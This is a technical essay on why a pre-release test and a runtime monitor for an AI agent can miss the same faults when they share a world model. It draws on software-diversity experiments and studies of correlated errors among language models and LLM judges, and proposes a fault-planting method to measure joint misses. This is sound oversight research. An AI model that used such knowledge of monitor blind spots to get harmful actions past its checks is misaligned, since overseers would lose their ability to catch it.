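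When two checks share a blind spot, making both better at detecting the faults they already represent barely reduces joint misses. If the miss rate for those faults falls from 5 to 1 per cent, each check's overall miss rate falls from 14 to 10.4 per cent. Joint misses would then fall from 1.96 to 1.08 per cent if the checks were independent, but with the shared blind spot they fall only from 9.25 to 9.03 per cent. A developer who tracked the two miss rates separately would see a clear improvement in each check and could wrongly assume that the pair had improved as much.

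### Repeating a check or adding a different one

When the second check is another run of the same method with fresh random choices, b(i) equals a(i) for every fault. The covariance is then the variance of a, which cannot be negative. Two runs of the same method therefore miss the same fault at least as often as they would if their misses were independent, and more often unless every fault is equally hard to find.

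In the example, a second run reduces the share of undetected faults from 14 to 9.25 per cent, but a third reduces it only to 8.6 per cent. After ten runs, it is still 6 per cent. If the model could not represent the hidden faults, their miss probability would be 100 per cent instead of 95, and no number of runs would find them.

A monitor that shares the test's world model is similar to a repeated run, but it checks the agent's real actions, so it may catch a fault that the simulated customers never triggered. This helps little when the model predicts the wrong result for the action, as with the 24-hour rule.

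With two different methods, the covariance can be positive or negative. Littlewood and colleagues use a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to compare a mixed pair with a repeated method:

E[ab] ≤ √(E[a²] E[b²])

Here E[a²] is the share of faults left after using the first method twice, and E[b²] is the share left after using the second twice. If these are equal, using each method once leaves no more faults than using either one twice. This condition matters because a different method may also be much worse.

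However, even a poor monitor can leave fewer faults undetected than a shared-model monitor if its world model is separate. If a monitor with an unrelated world model misses each fault with the same probability m, it and the original test together miss 0.14m of the faults. This is less than the 9.25 per cent missed with the shared-model monitor as long as m is below 66 per cent. For example, a separate monitor that misses 60 per cent of faults leaves only 8.4 per cent undetected when combined with the test, although the shared-model monitor misses just 14 per cent on its own.

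The comparison applies only to faults that the test had a chance to find. If a software update introduces a fault after release and nobody repeats the test, the monitor is the only check, and a miss rate of 14 per cent is far better than one of 60 per cent.

### Counting harm instead of faults

A fault that misspells a customer's name matters less than one that pays the customer twice. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat their analysis with each fault weighted by its share of the program's failures. We can go one step further and weight each fault by its share of the expected harm, which is how often it occurs multiplied by the average loss. Calling this share h(i), we get

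Share of harm that gets past both = Σ h(i) a(i) b(i) = E_h[a] E_h[b] + Cov_h(a, b)

where the subscript means that the averages use the harm weights.

Hidden faults may well do more harm than others. In the refund example, the world model misrepresents exactly those payments that the shop cannot recover. If 10 per cent of faults lie in the test's blind spot, and each does three times as much harm as any other fault, they cause 25 per cent of the harm.

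| Share of each blind spot in common | Faults missed by both | Harm missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.25% | 22.75% |
| Half | 5.20% | 12.25% |
| None | 1.15% | 1.75% |

When both checks have the same blind spot, each misses 27.5 per cent of the harm on its own. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 7.6 per cent of the harm, but the figure is 22.75 per cent. Giving the checks completely separate blind spots prevents 21 percentage points of harm, compared with 8.1 points when we count faults.

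Weighting faults by harm can also make a shared model look better. If each hidden fault did a third as much harm as one that was not hidden, only 3.5 per cent of the harm would get past both checks. The number of joint misses is therefore a poor guide to the value of a second model unless the developer also knows how much harm the hidden faults would do.

### One world model or two

In the examples above, the blind spots are known. But before developers build a world model, they don't know what it will get wrong, because that depends on chance events such as which records end up in the training data and who writes the rules. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show how to include this uncertainty in a related problem, where developers debug two separately written programs with the same tests.

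Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random program still fails on input x after debugging with test set t, and let ζ(x) be the average over all the test sets that the testers might have drawn. If each program gets its own random test set, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one test set T,

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var_T(ξ(x, T))

Because the two programs share tests, their failures are not conditionally independent. Even for a known input, one program's failure suggests that the test set was weak for that input, which makes the other program's failure more likely. Popov and Littlewood say their method seems applicable to "any kind of commonality", but they did not apply it to world models. The following calculation adapts their result.

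Let M be a world model drawn at random from all those that a developer's process might produce. The test and the monitor miss fault i with probabilities a(i, M) and b(i, M), whose averages over the possible models are ā(i) and b̄(i). Suppose that the two checks miss independently once we know both the fault and the models they use. With two separately drawn models, the probability of a joint miss is ā(i)b̄(i). With one shared model, it is

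P(both miss fault i) = ā(i) b̄(i) + Cov_M(a(i, M), b(i, M))

Suppose half of the possible models are blind to a particular fault. A check misses the fault 95 per cent of the time with a blind model and 5 per cent of the time with any other, so its average miss rate is 50 per cent. With separate draws, both checks miss the fault 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time. With a shared draw, either both are blind or neither is, and the joint miss rate is

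0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 45.25 per cent

The added covariance is 20.25 percentage points. The maximum possible is 25 points, which occurs when half of the models always miss the fault and the other half never do.

The 45.25 per cent is an average over models that the developer might have built. With the model the developer actually shares, both checks miss the fault 90.25 per cent of the time if the model is blind to it and 0.25 per cent of the time if it is not. With separate models, there is also a 50 per cent chance that exactly one is blind to the fault, in which case both checks miss it 4.75 per cent of the time.

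#### Errors that a second model would repeat

Averaging over all faults, the joint miss rate with a shared model is

E[ā]E[b̄] + Cov(ā, b̄) + E[Cov_M(a, b)]

The term Cov(ā, b̄) reflects faults that are hard to detect with any model the developer might build, for example because of gaps in the shop's logs or a mistake in its payments handbook. E[Cov_M(a, b)] reflects mistakes that vary from model to model, such as coding errors. Building a second model removes only this term.

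We return to the first example, in which each model has a blind spot covering 10 per cent of faults, and vary how much of that blind spot would appear in every model.

| Part of the blind spot that every model has | Joint misses with separate models | Joint misses with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Half of it, the rest random | 5.4% | 9.25% |
| None of it, all random | 1.96% | 9.25% |

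A developer who measured how often both checks missed the same fault when they shared a model would find 9.25 per cent in all three cases. The developer could tell from this that the overlap was a problem, but not whether a second model would solve it.

The way teams debug two models also affects how many errors the models share. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, considers two separately written programs that start with some of the same faults. If testing removes faults from both in the same order, and that order is unrelated to how common each mistake is, the proportion of faults they share stays about the same. If testing removes faults at random from each program, the proportion falls. This may also apply to world models, since they are programs too. If two models initially shared 40 per cent of their errors, random testing that removed three quarters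 of the errors from each would reduce the shared proportion to 10 per cent, whereas identical tests could leave it at 40 per cent.

#### When a shared model could be better

Popov and Littlewood point out that sharing can save money. If creating tests is expensive and running them is cheap, it may be better to combine two test sets and run all the tests on both programs than to give each program its own set. Similarly, a developer could spend the budget for two world models on one better model. If this halved the blind spot to 5 per cent of faults, two checks sharing that model would both miss 4.75 per cent of faults. That is slightly better than the 5.2 per cent for two cheaper models whose blind spots half overlap, but worse than the 1.15 per cent for two with no overlap.

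The covariance from sharing could even be negative. For example, a very detailed model might help the test find a fault but run too slowly for the monitor to finish its forecast in time. Popov and Littlewood allow for negative covariance in their problem, but say it is unclear how realistic this is.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers usually describe common-cause failures with a single number, the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then βQ is the probability of a common-cause failure, and (1 − β)Q is the probability that a component fails for its own reasons. Bishop combines these as

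Q_pair = βQ + (1 − β)²Q²

In the example with one blind spot, Q is 0.14 and Q_pair is 0.0925, so β is 9/14, or about 0.64. Of each check's 14 per cent miss rate, 9 percentage points have a common cause and 5 do not. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.09 + 0.05², or 9.25 per cent, as before. The monitor repeats 66 per cent of test misses, slightly more than β, because the 66 per cent also includes faults that both checks miss by coincidence.

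If the two checks share half of each blind spot, β is about 0.30. If they share none, the equation gives −0.08, which is impossible because a proportion cannot be negative. The beta factor therefore cannot describe two checks that miss the same fault less often than independent checks would.

A value of 0.64, or 64 per cent, is very high for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, that gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that make decisions, and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that carry out a shutdown. An engineer who used 10 per cent here would predict that both checks miss the same fault 3 per cent of the time, a third of the true figure.

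Beta can be much higher for software, because identical copies contain identical defects. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted a scoring scheme for nuclear plant hardware, raising the maximum beta from about 0.3 to 0.999 for software. It applied the scheme to eight processors in a reactor shutdown system that all ran the same program. The software's beta was 0.43 for the whole group and 0.57 for pairs that also received the same sensor readings. The corresponding hardware figures were 0.045 and 0.12.

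These results make 0.64 plausible for checks that share a world model, but they don't confirm it. Shorthill and colleagues had little failure data, so they calculated their values from expert scores for features such as diversity and testing. The basic model also assumes identical components, but a test and a monitor are different. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses an average failure rate for different components, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates differ widely.

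### Where the assumptions break

These formulas all average over possible faults, and sometimes over possible models too, but the agent a particular shop releases has particular faults. If it has only one fault, and that fault is in the shared blind spot, the chance that both checks miss it is 90.25 per cent, not the average of 9.25 per cent. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues warn that average results do not support strong claims about a specific system.

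The example also treats all represented faults as equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that each check misses the same tenth of those faults half the time and none of the others. The average miss rate for represented faults is still 5 per cent, but joint misses rise from 9.25 to 11.3 per cent when the checks have the same blind spot. With separate blind spots, they rise from 1.15 to 2.95 per cent if the faults represented by both models follow this pattern. Grouping faults into broad classes can therefore make separate models look more effective than they are. In the railway signalling data that Littlewood and colleagues used to illustrate their model, grouping happened to make little difference to the estimate for two different methods.

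Conditional independence fails if the checks share a source of random error besides the world model, such as a judge that misclassifies certain outcomes. The same adaptation of Popov and Littlewood's formula can account for this if M represents the shared judge, camera or alarm threshold. If the checks share several of these, M has to represent them in combination, because their effects may not be additive.

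In their reliability calculations, Littlewood and colleagues assume that developers remove every fault they detect. If one repair in five fails, the share of faults that get past both the test and the monitor rises from 9.25 to 10.2 per cent. Popov and Littlewood also assume a perfect oracle, which recognises every failure in a test. If the oracle or the repairs are imperfect, their model gives only upper and lower limits on the probability that both programs fail.

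The fault-detection model allows at most one fault for each input, but two faults can interact. For example, an agent might calculate refunds as zero and also pay them twice. The duplicate payments do no harm until someone corrects the amount, so a test run before the correction would have little chance of revealing this more serious fault.

A fault that survives testing can cause many harmful actions, and the monitor can miss any of them. If it misses each one independently with a probability of 5 per cent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one in ten. For irreversible losses, b(i) should therefore be the probability that the monitor misses at least one harmful action over the whole period of use, which may be much higher than its miss rate for a single action.

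Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently and that their probabilities do not change. But a fraudster who learns that the shop cannot recover instant-settlement refunds may send every false claim through that provider. If all the harm depended on faults in the shared blind spot, the share of harm that got past both checks would rise to 90.25 per cent, even though neither check had become worse at detecting a given fault.

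## Evidence on whether separately built systems fail together

Nobody has measured how much the blind spots of two world models overlap. Software engineers have measured overlapping failures in separately written programs and in different methods of finding faults, and AI researchers have measured them in language models. Most of these systems were built or run separately, so the evidence is more useful for estimating how much protection a second world model might give than how much damage a shared one does.

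### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In N-version programming, engineers use separately written versions of a program, and a voting system accepts the output that most versions produce. This approach assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

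In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that would read radar data, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program. A single wrong output counted as a failure on that input.

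Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate P, the probability that at least two programs would fail on the same input by coincidence. If n is the number of inputs and K the number of joint failures observed, then

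z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

gives the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. The failure rates imply about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed, and z was 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Failures were much more strongly correlated in some pairs of programs than in others. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

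Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical precision, not to the specification. But a shared misconception did not always cause many joint failures. The cosine fault made each affected program fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

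Two teams that build world models could share a misconception in the same way. The students' specification at least contained everything they needed to get the right answer. Teams whose data have the same gap lack a fact they need, so their blind spots could overlap more than the students' did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

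The critics mainly objected that the students had followed no rigorous development process, and that a better one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. They also pointed out that no controlled experiment had shown that a different process reduced joint failures.

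Critics also called 200 test cases inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were only used to screen programs for the experiment. They added that extensive testing might not have helped much. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that such testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest this is because people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

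Knight and Leveson also disagreed with one critic about what counts as a joint failure. The critic held that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if several programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson responded that a system has also failed if it cannot produce a correct output when one is needed. This dispute does not arise for a test and a monitor, because if both approve a harmful action, it goes ahead whether or not they made the same mistake.

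Finally, the critics cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence.

Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA experiment in which students at four universities wrote 20 programs for an aircraft navigation instrument. The development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs would fail independently. The critics' doubts about scale are harder to dismiss, since all these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson themselves said their result might not extend to other applications.

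### How much a second program still helps

Diversity can still be useful when programs do not fail independently, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. From their published counts, we can calculate how much a second or third program would have helped on average.

| Event | Observed per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | – |
| Two programs fail together | 13 | 0.36 |
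| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

Two programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but a second, separately written program would still have been very useful. Two copies of the same program would have failed together on all 702 inputs, and replacing one copy with a separately written program would have removed 98 per cent of those joint failures. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing a shared model with separate ones.

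Later experiments also found large benefits. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.6 per cent for one program to 0.02 per cent for three, according to Knight and Leveson's reply.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk describe an experiment in which 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same navigation instrument from an improved specification. Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's critics. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 random tests. The other four produced 57 joint failures, all involving one poor-quality program whose team had hard-coded the answers to particular test cases.

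Given their failure rates, those four programs would have had about 63 joint failures if they had failed independently, slightly more than the 57 observed. One pair failed together three times as often as expected, while another pair had no joint failures when about 17 were expected. The results give some support to the critics' view that a clearer specification and a better process can reduce overlap, but four faulty programs are too few to establish this.

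Cai and colleagues estimate that three programs would be 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one. This seems too high for majority voting, because their calculation counts each pair of programs in only one possible group of three, although each pair belongs to 32. With this corrected, the simplest version of their estimate makes three programs about 460 times as reliable as one.

van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on a far larger collection, more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to an online programming contest. For reliable programs, using a pair instead of a single program reduced the probability of an undetected failure about a hundredfold on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Writing the two programs in different languages added only a little, at least for C, C++ and Pascal.

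Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, which examine whether a program's output is plausible or consistent. These helped much less than a second program, and less consistently, because it was largely luck whether a check suited the faults that programmers had actually made. A runtime monitor for an AI agent is often more like such a check than like a second agent doing the same task. Giving the monitor its own world model may therefore remove a shared source of error, but the monitor may still not look for the faults the agent actually has. However, the contest programs were small, and van der Meulen could not control how people wrote them.

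### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screening. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

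Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the benefit varied widely between groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, out of the 429 inputs on which a vote could go wrong. This suggests that many of the programs contained practically the same fault. A group with two of those programs got almost no benefit from voting, and a developer choosing three programs could not have known beforehand whether they had picked such a group.

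Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had given their students the same specification but blamed none of the common faults on it. One possible reason is that the students could ask questions by email, and Knight and Leveson sent everyone a correction if a question exposed a general flaw. The AI agents had only the written text. Two world models that AI agents build from one payments handbook could likewise contain the same misreading, even if the agents come from different companies.

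*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found a similar pattern in a broader test of 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, this proportion was below 30 per cent. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault, so counting joint failures can understate how much two programs have in common.

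### Code checkers and testers on the railways

These experiments all compare programs that do the same job, whereas a pre-release test and a runtime monitor are different ways of detecting faults. The closest analogy is a railway signalling study that Littlewood and colleagues used to illustrate their model of fault detection. It compared people who read the code with people who tested what the program did.

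The researchers trained university students in either code checking or testing and gave them two simulated signalling programs. Each program contained eight seeded faults, taken from real ones found at signalling contractors, and either method could in principle detect all of them. After exclusions, the results covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. For each fault, the share of checkers who missed it estimates a(i), and the share of testers who missed it estimates b(i). Averaging the products a(i)b(i) gives the share of faults that would get past both one checker and one tester.

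| Methods used | Faults missed in Program 1 | Faults missed in Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 1, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence would predict, so the covariance between the two sets of miss rates was slightly positive. In Program 2, the pair did clearly better than independence would predict, and the covariance was negative. The methods complemented each other well in Program 2. Checkers missed one fault 81 per cent of the time and testers 28 per cent, while checkers missed another fault 15 per cent of the time and testers 94 per cent.

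The change of sign shows that overlap depends on which faults a program contains as well as on the two methods. With eight faults, a single one can also change the sign. In Program 1, every checker and 86 per cent of testers found one fault. Leaving it out makes the covariance negative. The mixed pair then misses 22.7 per cent of the remaining faults, compared with 24.5 per cent expected under independence. A developer who measured the overlap between a test and a monitor on a few seeded faults could easily get the sign wrong for the faults that matter.

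The sign of the covariance also does not determine which combination is best. In Program 1, one checker and one tester missed fewer faults than two people using the same method, despite the positive covariance. Littlewood and colleagues also calculated results for a hypothetical program where half of the faults involved train route labels, which checkers found especially hard. The covariance would be negative, but two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair, because testing would be the stronger method for that program.

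Nobody in the study observed a checker and a tester miss the same fault. The study used separate groups of people, and its calculation assumes conditional independence, which is reasonable for people working separately. A shared world model would add a further covariance that the railway figures leave out. The study also excluded faults that one method could never find. Its results are therefore good evidence that different detection methods can complement each other, but they probably overstate how well two methods do so when they use the same model.

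### How similar language models' mistakes are

A developer might try to avoid shared errors by building the test and the monitor on language models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different such models are. They analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

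For the multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

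This measure does not directly give the rate of joint misses, because it covers only questions that both models get wrong and does not show how common those questions are. It is also uninformative when the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe". Two checks that are both wrong about a harmful action must both have called it safe, so their agreement is always 100 per cent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that includes all the questions. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

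κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The result is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong, six of them in common. They agree on 92 questions, but independent models would agree on 82, so κ is 10/18, or 0.56. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each answer, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

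Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar by this measure. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

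They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model's as 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. Excluding the judge's own model from a comparison therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result. In an agent test, a language model used as the oracle may overlook mistakes that it would also make, even if the agent comes from a different company. However, this evidence concerns mistakes shared by an agent and its judge, rather than by a test and a monitor.

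### Newer models and panels of judges

Studies published in 2026 confirm that different models, including some of the most capable, often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models as judges choosing the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Among judges from Google's Gemini family, it was 0.40, so using judges from different companies did not visibly lower the correlation. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07.

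If two checks are each wrong with probability m and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability m² + r·m(1 − m). The leading judges were wrong about 11 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.42, two of them would both be wrong on 5.3 per cent of items, compared with 1.2 per cent if their errors were independent and 11 per cent if they were the same judge making the same errors. Switching to another company's model would therefore remove about half of the joint errors.

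Researchers often express the same result as a number of "effective votes", the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. For k judges with an average error correlation of r, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the six leading judges to 1.88. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

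*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why it matters how a system combines its checks. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. If either the test or the monitor can stop an agent's action, only one of them needs to detect the danger, whereas a majority vote can overrule a correct minority. But a false alarm from either check also stops the agent.

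Evidence on shared developers is mixed. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more overlap within a company, but in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models from the same family were not distinguishably more similar than others. When the small models in that study made rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Zhao and colleagues' experiment points in a similar direction, since another company's predictor gave an agent no more protection than the agent's own model did.

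The estimation study also provides a real example of conditional independence. After the researchers accounted for the question and the run, the remaining errors of two answers from the same model were nearly uncorrelated. The strong overall correlation arose because some questions produced errors from a model every time. When the researchers accounted only for the question, the remaining correlation was as high as 0.65 for one model, because its prompt varied between runs but not within them. Sharing a prompt version made otherwise separate errors correlated, as sharing a world model could.

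### Forecasting errors and shared luck

Predicting the future seems closer to a world model's job than answering exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

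Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", but a correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence of this than it appears. Both errors subtract the same outcome, so an unpredictable event pushes them in the same direction whatever the models think. Suppose two forecasters each choose a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, without looking at the question or at each other's answers. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the guesses a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is

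(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The forecasters' correlation is almost as high as that of the three language models, even though the forecasters have nothing in common. Correlation alone therefore cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared bad luck. The comparison doesn't show that the models were independent, however, because their forecasts were much better than random guesses.

The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. In monitoring, if two world models both overestimate the chance that a reversal will succeed, both may treat a permanent loss as recoverable. But the study did not test predictions about the effects of an agent's actions, so it gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

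### Why different companies' models can share a blind spot

Companies train their language models on much of the same public text. If most web pages and manuals say that a shop can reverse a refund within a day, models from several companies may learn this as the normal rule. Spiro also suggests that training on human feedback and similar architectures may make models behave alike, but his study could not separate these explanations.

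Some errors may come from the people who wrote the training text. Spiro compared the models' average bias on five types of question with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT was released, and found a correlation of 0.87. With only five data points, this only hints that the models inherited human mistakes. If they did, adding a human reviewer would not always provide an independent check either.

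Even models with completely different training data and architectures can lack the same local fact. If the instant-settlement provider's terms appear only in a private contract, giving one model the contract would reduce the errors they share more than replacing that model with another company's would.

### From exam questions to real hazards

We can't use two world models' agreement on exam questions to predict how often they will miss the same hazard in an agent's environment. Exam questions normally contain the facts needed to answer them or ask about widely known facts, but hazards often depend on local details that nobody thought to include. Nair and colleagues found that, in business software, models that predict the effects of actions do very badly when they lack the local rules.

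Multiple-choice questions also limit models to a few possible wrong answers. If one of these looks attractive, many models may choose it, which raises their measured agreement. A world model has to generate its own predictions, and over a long task its early mistakes affect its later predictions. Two models that make the same mistake on an exam question could make different predictions after twenty steps, and two models with different knowledge could both fail to predict the same accident.

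Low overall similarity between two models can also be misleading, because they could differ on hundreds of harmless details and still both wrongly predict that an irreversible payment is safe.

Suppose the shop compares two companies' models by asking, "This provider settles refunds at once and never returns them. Can the shop recover a duplicate refund?" Both models answer no, so the comparison shows no shared error. In a simulated test and later in the monitor, the same models receive only "refund, order 71, £40, provider C". Neither has information about provider C's terms, and both wrongly predict that the shop can get the money back.

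## How to measure joint misses

To measure how often the two checks on a particular agent miss the same fault, a developer can plant known faults in copies of the agent and run both checks on every copy.

### Running both checks on every fault

1. List the faults to plant, and confirm that each one does harm in the real environment or in a replica that runs the real code.
2. Put one fault into a copy of the agent and run the whole pre-release test. Count a catch only if the result would have stopped the release.
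3. Run the same copy in the real environment or the replica with the monitor switched on, in situations that trigger the fault. Do this even if the test caught the fault. Count a miss if a harmful action goes ahead.
4. Run both checks on copies with no planted fault, so that a check can't score well by raising an alarm every time.

The evidence of harm has to come from outside the world model. A shop that used its own simulator for the first step would conclude that duplicate refunds through the instant-settlement provider are harmless and drop them from the list.

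An alarm that sounds after the money has gone counts as a miss. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety research, likewise treats detection and successful recovery as separate outcomes. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful rule for doubtful cases, which is to record an abstention when evidence is missing or unreliable instead of assuming that all is well. The team used a camera to check smart-home agents, and relied on it only after confirming that it could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one.

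Each fault also needs several runs, because agents don't always behave the same way twice. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that in identical reruns of one model, with its randomness setting at zero, the answers to 8 per cent of questions changed between correct and incorrect. The developer should decide beforehand how many runs a check must miss before the fault counts as missed.

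Suppose a developer plants 100 faults and gets these results:

| | Monitor misses | Monitor catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test misses | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Test catches | 5 | 81 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Of 100 faults, testing misses 14, the monitor misses 14, and both miss 9. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 2. The monitor misses 64 per cent of the faults that testing misses (9 of 14), but only 6 per cent of those that testing catches (5 of 86).

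### Why the 64 per cent matters most

Developers repair the 86 faults that the test catches, so the released agent contains the other 14. Applying the monitor's overall miss rate to these 14 gives an estimate of two missed faults, but the monitor misses nine, or 64 per cent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) makes a similar distinction in theory. It defines expected loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. If a failure means a fault that survives testing, the monitor mainly affects the second factor, and its 64 per cent miss rate measures how well it does so.

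Separate benchmark scores can't supply this figure. All of the following results are consistent with two checks that each miss 14 faults in 100:

| Faults missed by both | Monitor's miss rate on faults that testing missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 14 | 100% |

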